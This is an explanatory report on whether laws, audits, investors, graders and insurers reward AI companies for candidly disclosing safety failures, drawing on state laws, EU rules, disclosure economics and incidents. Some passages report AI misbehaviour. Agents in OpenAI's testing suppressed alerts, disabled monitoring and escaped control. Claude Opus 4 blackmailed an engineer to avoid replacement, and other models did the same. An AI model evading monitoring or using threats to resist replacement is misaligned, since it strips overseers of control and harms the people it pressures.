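| EU AI Act | Tests, risk management and incident reports for the most capable models; no general duty to hire an auditor | Misleading answers to the European Commission can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission considers commitments under the Code of Practice when it sets a fine |
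| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Risk reports to the EU's AI Office; outside evaluation, with exceptions | Covered by the Act | Leniency for signatories in the first year |

The three state laws on frontier developers resemble each other because lawmakers copied from California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as closely following the definitions and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The main difference is that SB 315 requires an audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the first state to require one.

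### Illinois makes silence harder

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit requirement to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check whether it complied. If auditors do this properly, they will cover the question about governance that METR and other reviewers have barely examined.

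The company chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

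An admission in that report could cost the company money, because failing to follow its own framework is a violation. The penalty depends on the violation's severity. The attorney general could decide not to sue a company that was candid, or a court might consider candour when judging severity, but neither is guaranteed.

However, a company can face a larger penalty if it lies about a shortfall. If it skips a test that its framework promised and its auditor reports this, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation. If the company also claims in public that it ran the test, it has made a false statement as well. If a court treats the false statement as a "subsequent" violation, the maximum for both is $4 million. This difference in effect rewards honesty, although lawmakers didn't design it to.

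Adding a formal discount would achieve little by itself, since the fine is small compared with what bad publicity might cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fine is $1 million and the bad publicity costs $3 million. Even if the state waived the fine, a company would confess only if it thought the chance of detection was above 75%. The yearly audit can raise that chance. If the auditor had an 80% chance of finding the skipped test, silence would cost an expected $3.2 million, while confessing would cost $3 million with the fine waived and up to $4 million without the waiver. A discount might therefore work if combined with audits. The example suggests that Illinois has adopted one half of a sensible scheme, the audits, but left out the discount.

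Incident reports get more protection than audit findings. The public can't obtain them through freedom of information requests, and the state's yearly summary will include them only in anonymous, combined form. This makes reporting less likely to bring bad publicity. But the reports also go to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under the Act, and there is no promise of leniency.

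The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It mostly covers cases involving death, injury or enormous damage, plus some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A company that finds, as Acme did, that its misuse filter was off for four months might not have to file an incident report.

### California offers a small reward

California once considered giving companies much more for being audited. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises an earlier draft of the bill, which could have protected developers from liability when someone sued over a certified model. The proposal resembled Fathom's plan for licensed auditors, which Scholl criticised.

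The governor signed a much weaker version of the bill in September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". No company has to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

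This prevents a company from gaining immunity by finding the most lenient auditor. It also makes it hard for a company to decide whether to order a tough audit, because a good report might help in court, but a bad report that the company ignored would be strong evidence for the other side. The text refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result, so a company with a terrible report could also cite its audit, though the injured person's lawyer would surely ask to read the report.

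The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, it bans unregistered auditors from selling or carrying out covered audits, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state can remove offenders from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. A company gains nothing directly by admitting a gap, but it may gain indirectly if customers start to trust a mixed report from a registered auditor more than a perfect one from an unknown firm.

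### Europe's year of leniency

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to NPR, the Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it. Under the Code's safety chapter, however, signatories commit to outside evaluation for models that pose systemic risks. They can skip it if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find qualified evaluators.

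Companies couldn't realistically meet every commitment on the day they signed the Code. The European Commission said that, during the first year, it would not treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as having broken the Code or violated the Act. It would assume they were acting in good faith and help them comply fully. The Commission's power to fine these companies began in August 2026.

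Of the AI laws here, this comes closest to giving companies time to fix their shortfalls. A company could sign, admit that it met only 14 of 20 commitments, and work on the rest without fear of a fine. But a company that signed and didn't disclose its gaps had the same protection, so the Commission rewarded signing more than candor. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Other parts of the AI Act explicitly give credit for self-reporting. National authorities, which handle most other violations, such as those involving high-risk hiring software, must consider how they learned of a violation, whether the company notified them, its cooperation and what it did to reduce the harm. The separate rules for fining developers of general-purpose models don't list notification as a factor. The Commission may still consider it, but a company that sells hiring software has a clearer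 legal reason to report its own violations than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

### Does this reward weak promises?

The state laws punish a company for breaking the promises in its own framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise as little as possible. Suppose one company's framework promises outside evaluators at least 20 working days before each release, and another's promises outside testing "where appropriate". If both give the evaluators four days, the first company has violated its framework, even though it made the better promise, and the second probably hasn't.

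A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was an early example of this problem. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported in February on the disagreement over whether OpenAI's framework required certain safeguards for any model with high cyber capabilities, or only for one that could also work by itself for long periods. OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous, although it had written the framework itself, and it may well be right about what it meant.

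Defenders of these laws can reasonably reply that companies can't leave out whatever they like. Illinois requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased model files, and the risks from using models internally. A company can weaken a promise, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so critics can compare it with the old one. The ban on misleading statements also applies outside the framework, so a company that advertises rigorous outside testing can't necessarily defend that claim by pointing to the words "where appropriate" in another document.

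This addresses the worry that companies will leave subjects out or quietly retreat from their promises, but not the worry that they will make precise but weak ones. A company could set its danger threshold so high that no model would reach it. If it then followed its framework perfectly, the auditor in Illinois would have to report full compliance. None of the three state laws sets a minimum level of safety that would prevent this, and the Illinois General Assembly only "encouraged" developers to match industry best practice in their disclosures about new models.

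### Promises without a statute

The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, pledging to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, NPR reports. If the outsiders find a risk, internal teams are supposed to deal with it while an independent board committee oversees the response, according to Desai. The accord gives a company no more legal protection for publishing a bad finding than for hiding it from the public.

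A false claim about following the accord could still be illegal, because federal law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against companies that deceive consumers, as it did when it challenged Workado's 98% figure. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation doesn't mean either company has broken the law.

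State attorneys general have gone further, mostly against OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June 2026, accusing the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. These states allege that OpenAI misled parents about the chatbot's safety while exposing children and other vulnerable users to dangerous advice. Texas has brought a similar case under its own consumer protection law, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

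The states still have to prove all of these allegations. OpenAI has defended its safeguards. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that an OpenAI spokesman conceded that no system is perfect and pointed to protections for younger users.

The suits give a company a better reason to be candid than any of the AI statutes do. According to Mint, the states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe without adequately disclosing its risks. A company that had described those risks plainly from the beginning would have a stronger defence against that accusation, though not against every claim, since the suits also concern how OpenAI designed the product and what data it collected from minors. In consumer protection cases, an early warning can be part of the defence, but admitting the risks after years of reassurance may help prove that the reassurance was false.

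### When a company's own reports appear in the complaint

California's suit against OpenAI comes closest to testing whether later candour helps a company. On 16 November the state sued over OpenAI's development and testing of models, including the July attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant monitoring, but failed to follow its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped.

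Some of the evidence in the complaint against OpenAI comes from the company itself. The complaint cites OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, also used two of OpenAI's reports. In one, the company disclosed that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In the other, it found that more capable models become harder to supervise.

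OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. He called the effort "extensive and transparent". OpenAI had also described the attack as a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued despite these disclosures. He wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the alleged practices, which could cost far more than a $1 million penalty under SB 53.

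A lawyer at another AI company could conclude that publishing such reports is a mistake, but if OpenAI had published less, Bonta's allegations about what it withheld might have been stronger. He alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

The attack itself is also a poor example of self-reporting. OpenAI has acknowledged that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so it could hardly have kept the attack secret. The report about monitoring alerts is a better example, because outsiders would have struggled to discover the problem themselves. The attorney general doesn't appear to have given OpenAI any credit for reporting it. Nobody can tell whether California would have sued sooner, or asked for more, if the company had hidden the problem and a former employee had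 revealed it.

### Employers that published nothing

New York City already requires some employers to publish the results of AI audits, but most employers in the main study published nothing. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or employees up for promotion. They must have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary showing how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and racial groups.

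Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about an automated tool. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some didn't use automated tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers make that decision themselves and don't have to explain it to anyone. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

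In December 2025, the New York State comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. It reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain that it hasn't been audited.

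An employer with a poor audit result has a reason not to publish it. Suppose its hiring tool selects 30% of the men who apply and 18% of the women. The ratio is 0.6, and US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Publishing that number gives rejected women a starting point for a lawsuit. An employer that doesn't publish can be fined $500 to $1,500 per violation under Local Law 144, and each day can count separately, so a year of violations could cost about half a million dollars. The expected cost is far lower if the city rarely notices violations.

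Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the study, told The Register that auditors he and his colleagues interviewed knew of employers that had paid for an audit and then declined to publish bad numbers. He thought the employers' lawyers were more afraid of the federal agency that enforces discrimination law than of the city. The legal risk of publishing corresponds to the $3 million publicity cost in the model, but it comes from a different law.

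The published results are therefore probably better than typical results. Readers also can't safely assume the worst about an employer that publishes nothing, because it may not have such tools.

Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Few companies in the world are big enough to qualify as large frontier developers, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed the required disclosure statements. If one of them has no audit report on its website in 2029, people will notice, whereas a missing report is hard to spot among thousands of employers that may or may not be exempt. A company could still redact too much or hire a lenient auditor.

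### Credit for confessing in other fields

US environmental regulators have used something close to Kaplow and Shavell's scheme since the 1990s. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that finds its own violation can avoid all of the punitive part of the fine, though the agency may still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The company must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally fix it within 60, and take steps to prevent a repeat. Violations that caused serious actual harm don't qualify. A company that meets every condition except having a systematic way of looking for violations gets 75% off the punitive part.

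The evidence on this policy is encouraging but limited. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if confessing protected them from prosecution. Both results fit the model, in which a company confesses when it expects to get caught and confessing brings little punishment. Penalty discounts without inspections would probably have produced fewer reports.

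*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), a later paper by the same two researchers, compared facilities that disclosed violations with similar ones that didn't. The disclosing facilities later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and regulators inspected them less. Facilities chose whether to disclose, though, so those that did may have had managers who already intended to improve, and the policy may not have caused all of the improvement.

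Companies also tend to report their less serious violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported under the policy were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself, and often concerned paperwork. Counting self-reports can therefore make a scheme look better than it is. For example, an AI company might promptly report a late document but not report that a model had tampered with its monitoring.

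Federal prosecutors offer a similar bargain for corporate crime. Under the Justice Department's Criminal Division policy, as revised in May 2025, the department will not prosecute a company that voluntarily reports misconduct, cooperates fully, fixes the problem and has no aggravating circumstances, though the company must give up its profits from the misconduct. A company that comes close to meeting these conditions can get a fine 75% below the low end of the applicable range. The department publishes its decisions not to prosecute, so a company that avoids conviction this way still faces publicity.

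When prosecutors tried an early form of this bargain for foreign bribery, they received 30 voluntary disclosures in 18 months, up from 18 in the previous 18 months. If companies had been equally likely to come forward in both periods, at least 30 of the 48 disclosures would fall in the second period by chance about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that the bargain led more companies to report, because other things also changed between the two periods and nobody knows how many bribes went unreported.

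Lawmakers could copy these discounts for AI companies, but they would have to change one condition. The environmental agency gives no credit for a violation that a company discovers through an audit the law already requires. If Illinois adopted that rule unchanged, the discount would not cover anything the yearly auditor found, and a company would have little reason to tell its auditor about a skipped test. The state could instead waive or cut the penalty for problems that a company discloses to the auditor in writing before the audit begins, and charge the full penalty for any others the auditor finds. Under such a rule, the defence contractor MORSECORP, which waited 11 months to correct its security score, would have received no discount, but a company would have had a reason to correct its score in the first week.

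## Do customers, investors, graders and the press reward candid reports?

American laws on frontier AI don't reduce penalties for companies that report their own shortfalls, so any reward for doing so would have to come from elsewhere. Customers might trust the company more, or journalists might criticize rivals that stay silent. Economists explained in 1981 why candor could be rewarded in this way, and in 1983 why it often won't be.

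### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose every AI company knows how good its safeguards are on a scale from 0 to 100, and companies are spread evenly across the scale. Publishing the score is free, nobody can fake one, and customers pay a company according to the score they believe it has.

If no company published its score, customers would assume each had the average, 50. A company with a score of 80 would be underrated by 30 points if it stayed silent, so it publishes, as does every other company above 50. Customers then infer that a silent company is below 50 and expect a score of 25. This makes publishing worthwhile for companies above 25, then for those above 12.5, and so on until only a company with a score of zero has nothing to gain. Economists call this "unravelling". Even a company with a poor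 score of 30 publishes it, because customers would otherwise assume a lower one.

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. For an AI company, this could be an auditor's fee, a trade secret that rivals learn, or a lawsuit that quotes the company's own report. Suppose the cost is 20, and let t be the score at which a company doesn't mind whether it publishes. If every company below t stays silent, customers expect a silent company to score t/2 on average, so

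t − 20 = t/2

t = 40

A company with a score of 41 keeps 21 after paying the cost of 20 to publish, and gets 20 if it stays silent, so it publishes. A company with a score of 39 would keep only 19, so it stays silent, as does every company with a lower score. When scores are spread evenly, the threshold for publishing is twice the cost, and no company publishes if the cost is 50 or more. The threshold would still be 40 if only companies scoring below 50 had to pay the 20. That assumption may be more realistic, since good results rarely lead to lawsuits.

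Unravelling also requires customers to know that a silent company has something to hide. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it stops if some companies may have no information. Suppose half the companies never tested their safeguards, and customers can't tell which half. Even if publishing is free, every tested company below about 41 then stays silent, because customers may take it for an untested company, and those average 50. The "null compliance" with Local Law 144 is an example.

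In a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested whether people notice when information is withheld. Some participants saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and others had to guess it. The first group mostly revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. The second group guessed too high when they saw nothing, so the first group benefited from withholding low numbers. Journalists are in a harder position than these participants, because nobody alerts them when a company doesn't publish a report.

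The argument also fails if companies can lie. If a company that scored 40 can claim 90 without being caught, customers will discount every claim, and a company that really scored 90 can't distinguish itself. A good audit prevents this, but its fee adds to the cost of reporting, which already keeps weak companies from disclosing their scores.

### Companies that admitted weak accounting controls

The closest evidence on what happens to candid companies comes from US financial reporting. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which took effect in November 2004, requires listed companies to report whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. The most serious kind of failure is called a "material weakness". If a company later restates its accounts, correcting figures it has already published, researchers can check whether it had warned investors about its controls.

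*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 of them had reported material weaknesses in their controls before restating and 525 hadn't. Of those 525, 314 admitted weak controls when they restated. So only 30% of the companies that ever acknowledged a weakness had done so before restating. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) had already found that companies that reported their weaknesses before restating were a minority, and that their share was shrinking.

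The researchers then compared what happened to the two groups after the restatement.

| What happened after the restatement | How much more likely it was for companies that had given a warning |
|---|---|
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took enforcement action | About 6% |
| Shareholders filed a class action | 5% to 10% |
| The company replaced its chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15% to 26% |
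| The company changed its auditor | 6% to 9% |

These comparisons control for the size of the misstatement, how long it lasted and how the share price reacted, among other things. The evidence on SEC action was weaker than the rest. Even when the researchers looked only at cases with signs of deliberate misreporting, companies that had kept quiet about their controls weren't punished more. Rice and colleagues suggest that after a published warning, managers can't plausibly claim they didn't know. Weber said he was mildly surprised that silent companies escaped punishment and much more surprised that candid ones suffered.

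This is worrying for an AI company deciding whether to admit a gap, but the study can't show that candour caused the penalties. The companies that gave a warning may have had worse problems that the researchers couldn't measure. A board that knew about the weakness may also have replaced the finance chief as a sensible way to fix it, rather than as a penalty for admitting it.

The sample also contains only companies that had to restate, so candour could reduce a company's overall risk of being sued even if the study's results are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies admit weak controls and 100 others hide them. The candid companies fix most of their problems, so only 10 of them later restate, compared with 30 of the silent ones. If shareholders sue four of the 10 and nine of the 30, a candid company that restates is more likely to be sued (40% against 30%). But across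 all 200 companies, shareholders have sued 4% of the candid ones and 9% of the silent ones.

Other research is mixed. A study that the American Accounting Association (2017) publicised links weak controls to later discoveries of fraud, and co-author Matthew Ege thought this might partly explain why companies are reluctant to report weaknesses. If a reported weakness is a warning sign of fraud, the SEC has a good reason to look harder at companies that report one. This study doesn't repeat the 2015 comparison, though. *The Timeliness of Bad Earnings News and Litigation Risk* (Donelson, McInnis and colleagues, 2012) found that companies that revealed disappointing earnings earlier were less likely to be sued.

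Investors seem to care whether companies fix the weaknesses they report. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2009) found that companies reporting weak controls had to offer shareholders a higher return, and that the required return fell once an auditor confirmed that the controls worked again. Ogneva, Subramanyam and Raghunandan (2007) found no such difference after accounting for other features of the companies. If the first study is right, a company that admits to weak controls pays more for capital until someone independent verifies the fix, which is a decent argument for having an auditor return soon.

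### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is probably the best example so far of an AI company voluntarily disclosing an embarrassing failure. Since May 2025, Anthropic had released models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. But until April 2026, these filters didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where people converse with models and rate their answers.

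The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with a model instead of only rating fixed answers. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors' screening couldn't have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker it worries about.

The cause was a flag, a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and the logging of what the filters would have caught. A search of the logs for dangerous requests would therefore have found nothing, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts.

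It had Claude Sonnet 5 look for harmful biological content in everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people look for weaknesses by trying to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

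Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short. That's plausible, but the check on the red-teaming transcripts looks weak. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. The attacker's dangerous questions would then have looked like ordinary work. By the method used for Acme's sample, if a check of 30 of the 378 transcripts finds nothing, up to about 9% of them could still be bad, and nobody outside Anthropic has reported how often Sonnet 5 misses things.

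In April 2026, Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms when an outsider reported that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The key gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no theft of model files or customer data.

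This admission compares well with Acme's paragraph about its thirteenth product. It gives dates, a cause, numbers and an account of what Anthropic checked. Anthropic also corrected its February report, which hadn't considered the feedback platforms, and now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low. It warned that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. But the public didn't learn about the gap until about four months after Anthropic found it.

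### How people reacted

Most of the early coverage was about topics other than the filter gap. The Next Web reported that Axios and many others led with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) put an unreleased model in the headline. The Next Web considered the filter gap more serious than either.

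Outlets that led on the gap were harsher. In French, Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* described an eleven-month hole in security. In Russian, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) called the two failures on the feedback platforms a picture of systemic failure. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) called the change to the chemical and biological rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade". "Quiet" is a bit unfair because Anthropic published the correction and the reason for it, though few people read all of Anthropic's 186-page report.

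Specialists gave Anthropic more credit. thezvi had been sceptical of such reports but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong. He found the report a moderately positive update overall, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and wouldn't have expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He also quotes Aaron Scher, who wrote that this was "not the kind of organizational competence that survives superintelligence" but praised Anthropic in the same post for releasing the information. Scher's reaction seems about right, since a disclosure can make you think less of how a company works but more of its honesty.

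Whether the praise is deserved depends on what Anthropic left out. Anthropic described its list of process failures as only a representative sample. It also had Claude review the misalignment section, and Claude objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an especially informative incident when it could have removed only the sensitive details. If the omitted failures are much worse than the published ones, thezvi was wrong to update in Anthropic's favour. Outside reviewers can help, but the only outside review of that section so far, by Jurkovic and colleagues, was light, and Anthropic had the right to veto it.

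The same report also changed the threshold for novel biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A company can be candid about a past failure while making a future one harder to declare, and readers should judge the two separately.

Anthropic said it had published the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. When The Next Web wrote about the report, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Later that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced wider monitoring and said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic was responding to the summer's hacking incidents, but such controls also address mistakes similar to those in the report.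 In a follow-up letter about the incidents, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone had noticed strange activity in the test environments before 23 July.

No regulator appears to have penalised Anthropic for the filter gap, and there is no public sign that customers left because of it. Many customers probably never heard about it, so this is weak evidence that they would forgive such a failure.

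In September Anthropic made a more flattering disclosure on the same subject. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the company had stopped bad actors from using its models for purposes including research that could have led to biological weapons.

### The blackmail test

The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test was far less serious than the filter gap, but many more people seem to remember it. In the model's May 2025 system card, Anthropic described a test in which Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails revealing that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs it threatened to expose the affair, even when the emails implied that its replacement shared its values.

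Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave Opus 4 little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The headlines left this out. The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and TechCrunch's was similar.

A month later Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which put 16 models from several companies through similar tests. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80% of the time. Claude was therefore not unusual. Most people came to associate it with blackmail largely because Anthropic had run the test first and published the result.

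Blackmail over an affair makes a better news story than a misused software flag, even though nobody was at risk in the blackmail test and the filter gap affected real conversations with 50,000 people. Similarly, in February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as very low, but NDTV's headline, *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, was about the worst behaviour in the report. A company that expects such coverage may still publish bad results, but it has a reason to describe them in a dull way.

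The blackmail story didn't noticeably deter investors. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, about three times its valuation in March. Investors were presumably more interested in its fast-growing sales and may have ignored the candour altogether.

### Companies that said less

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a shorter document similar to a system card, until weeks later. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI, and in August 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments. Neither omission became nearly as well known as Claude's blackmail, though the press also had a more striking story about Grok that July, because it had just posted praise of Hitler.

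These cases can't establish that companies do better by staying silent. The companies differ in size, fame and products, and the failures they would have disclosed are unknown. Rivals that don't report a gap like Anthropic's may have no such gap, may not have looked for one, or may have found one and kept quiet. Looking only at famous disclosures also exaggerates the harm candour does to companies, because it leaves out the many unflattering results in system cards that no journalist picked up.

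The hacking incidents of 2026 offer a closer comparison, because Anthropic found its own cases, while OpenAI heard about its attack from the victim, Hugging Face. California later sued OpenAI, but that attack was much larger and involved hundreds of agents, so the state might well have treated the companies differently even if both had come forward first.

Experiments can hold the failure constant. In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen had people read about a company in a crisis and varied who broke the news. Readers found the company more credible when it had revealed the problem itself. This supports disclosing a problem before the press reports it, but it doesn't show whether a company should disclose one that would otherwise stay secret, because every reader in the experiment learned about the crisis.

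### Two ways to grade an honest weak result

Graders ask every company the same questions, so they can notice more reliably than the press when a company leaves something out. What they reward depends on their scoring rules.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on disclosure. Its December 2025 edition has 100 indicators, each worth one point if a company discloses the required information. Suppose a company's tests show that its safeguards stop only 60% of attacks. If it publishes this with enough detail, it earns the same point as a company whose safeguards stop 99%, but it gets no point if it withholds the result.

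The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index rewards candour about as directly as a grade can, but a high score is little evidence of safety. IBM came first with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, partly because the researchers made the questions harder. The researchers check whether a company has disclosed something, but in most cases they can't check whether the disclosure is true.

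The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also judges what companies do. The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read the evidence and give each company a grade from A to F in each domain, using absolute standards and their own weights. The institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential.

Honestly reporting a weak result may therefore raise a company's score in the information-sharing domain, which includes incident reporting and whether the company answered the institute's survey, but it may lower the score in risk assessment or current harms, where the experts consider how good the tests and safeguards are. If the six domains count equally, moving up one step in one of them, say from B to B+, adds about 0.05 to the overall score. A company that gains one step for disclosing a failure and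 loses one for the failure itself ends up with the same overall score. If it loses a step in two domains, it would have scored better by hiding the failure.

Candor earned Alibaba only limited credit. The institute praised it for disclosing its models' misaligned tendencies more openly than its peers did, but still gave it an F for risk assessment and a D- overall. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, which the institute attributes partly to relatively strong transparency. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for existential safety, which covers preventing catastrophe from much more powerful AI.

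Companies that stay silent also do poorly in this index. DeepSeek and Mistral have no published safety framework, and both got an F overall. The reviewers also criticised "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations. Marking companies down for silence is fairly close to what Grossman and Milgrom would recommend. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the next edition should show how the experts treat Anthropic's filter gap.

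A company could score well on Stanford's index by describing terrible safeguards in detail, and could raise its score on the institute's by hiding a failure that nobody else is likely to find. Graders could address both weaknesses by publishing separate grades for candour and safety, and by giving a worse safety grade for a missing result than for a mediocre one.

### What buyers ask for

Large customers can reward a company directly for candour, but so far most only ask whether a document exists. Business customers commonly require a SOC 2 report before they buy software, and some also ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Customers who read the exceptions in a report can see which problems the supplier admitted, but if they only check that the report exists, the supplier gets no credit for candour and may be frightened into hiding problems, as DeepDelver's company was.

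The US government has gone a little further for language models. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to get certain documents from suppliers, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. The requirement is meant to keep political bias out of the models that agencies buy. It sets no pass mark for dangerous capabilities, so a supplier whose card candidly reports weak results could still qualify.

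The Pentagon's conditional status for contractors is the clearest case of a buyer accepting an admitted gap. No large buyer of frontier AI is known to offer similar terms for admitted safety gaps. Some audit firms expect customers to demand independent AI audits as routinely as they now demand SOC 2 reports. They may be right, but they have a financial interest in that prediction because they sell the audits.

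### What insurers ask for

Insurance law already punishes some failures to be candid. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, a business must tell its insurer about every material circumstance it knows or ought to know. Suppose a company carelessly fails to mention that its misuse filter is often off, and pays a premium of £100,000 when the insurer would have charged £250,000 had it known. The insurer can then pay only 40% of a claim, so the company would receive £4 million for a £10 million loss. If the company hid the problem deliberately, the insurer can refuse to pay anything and keep the premium.

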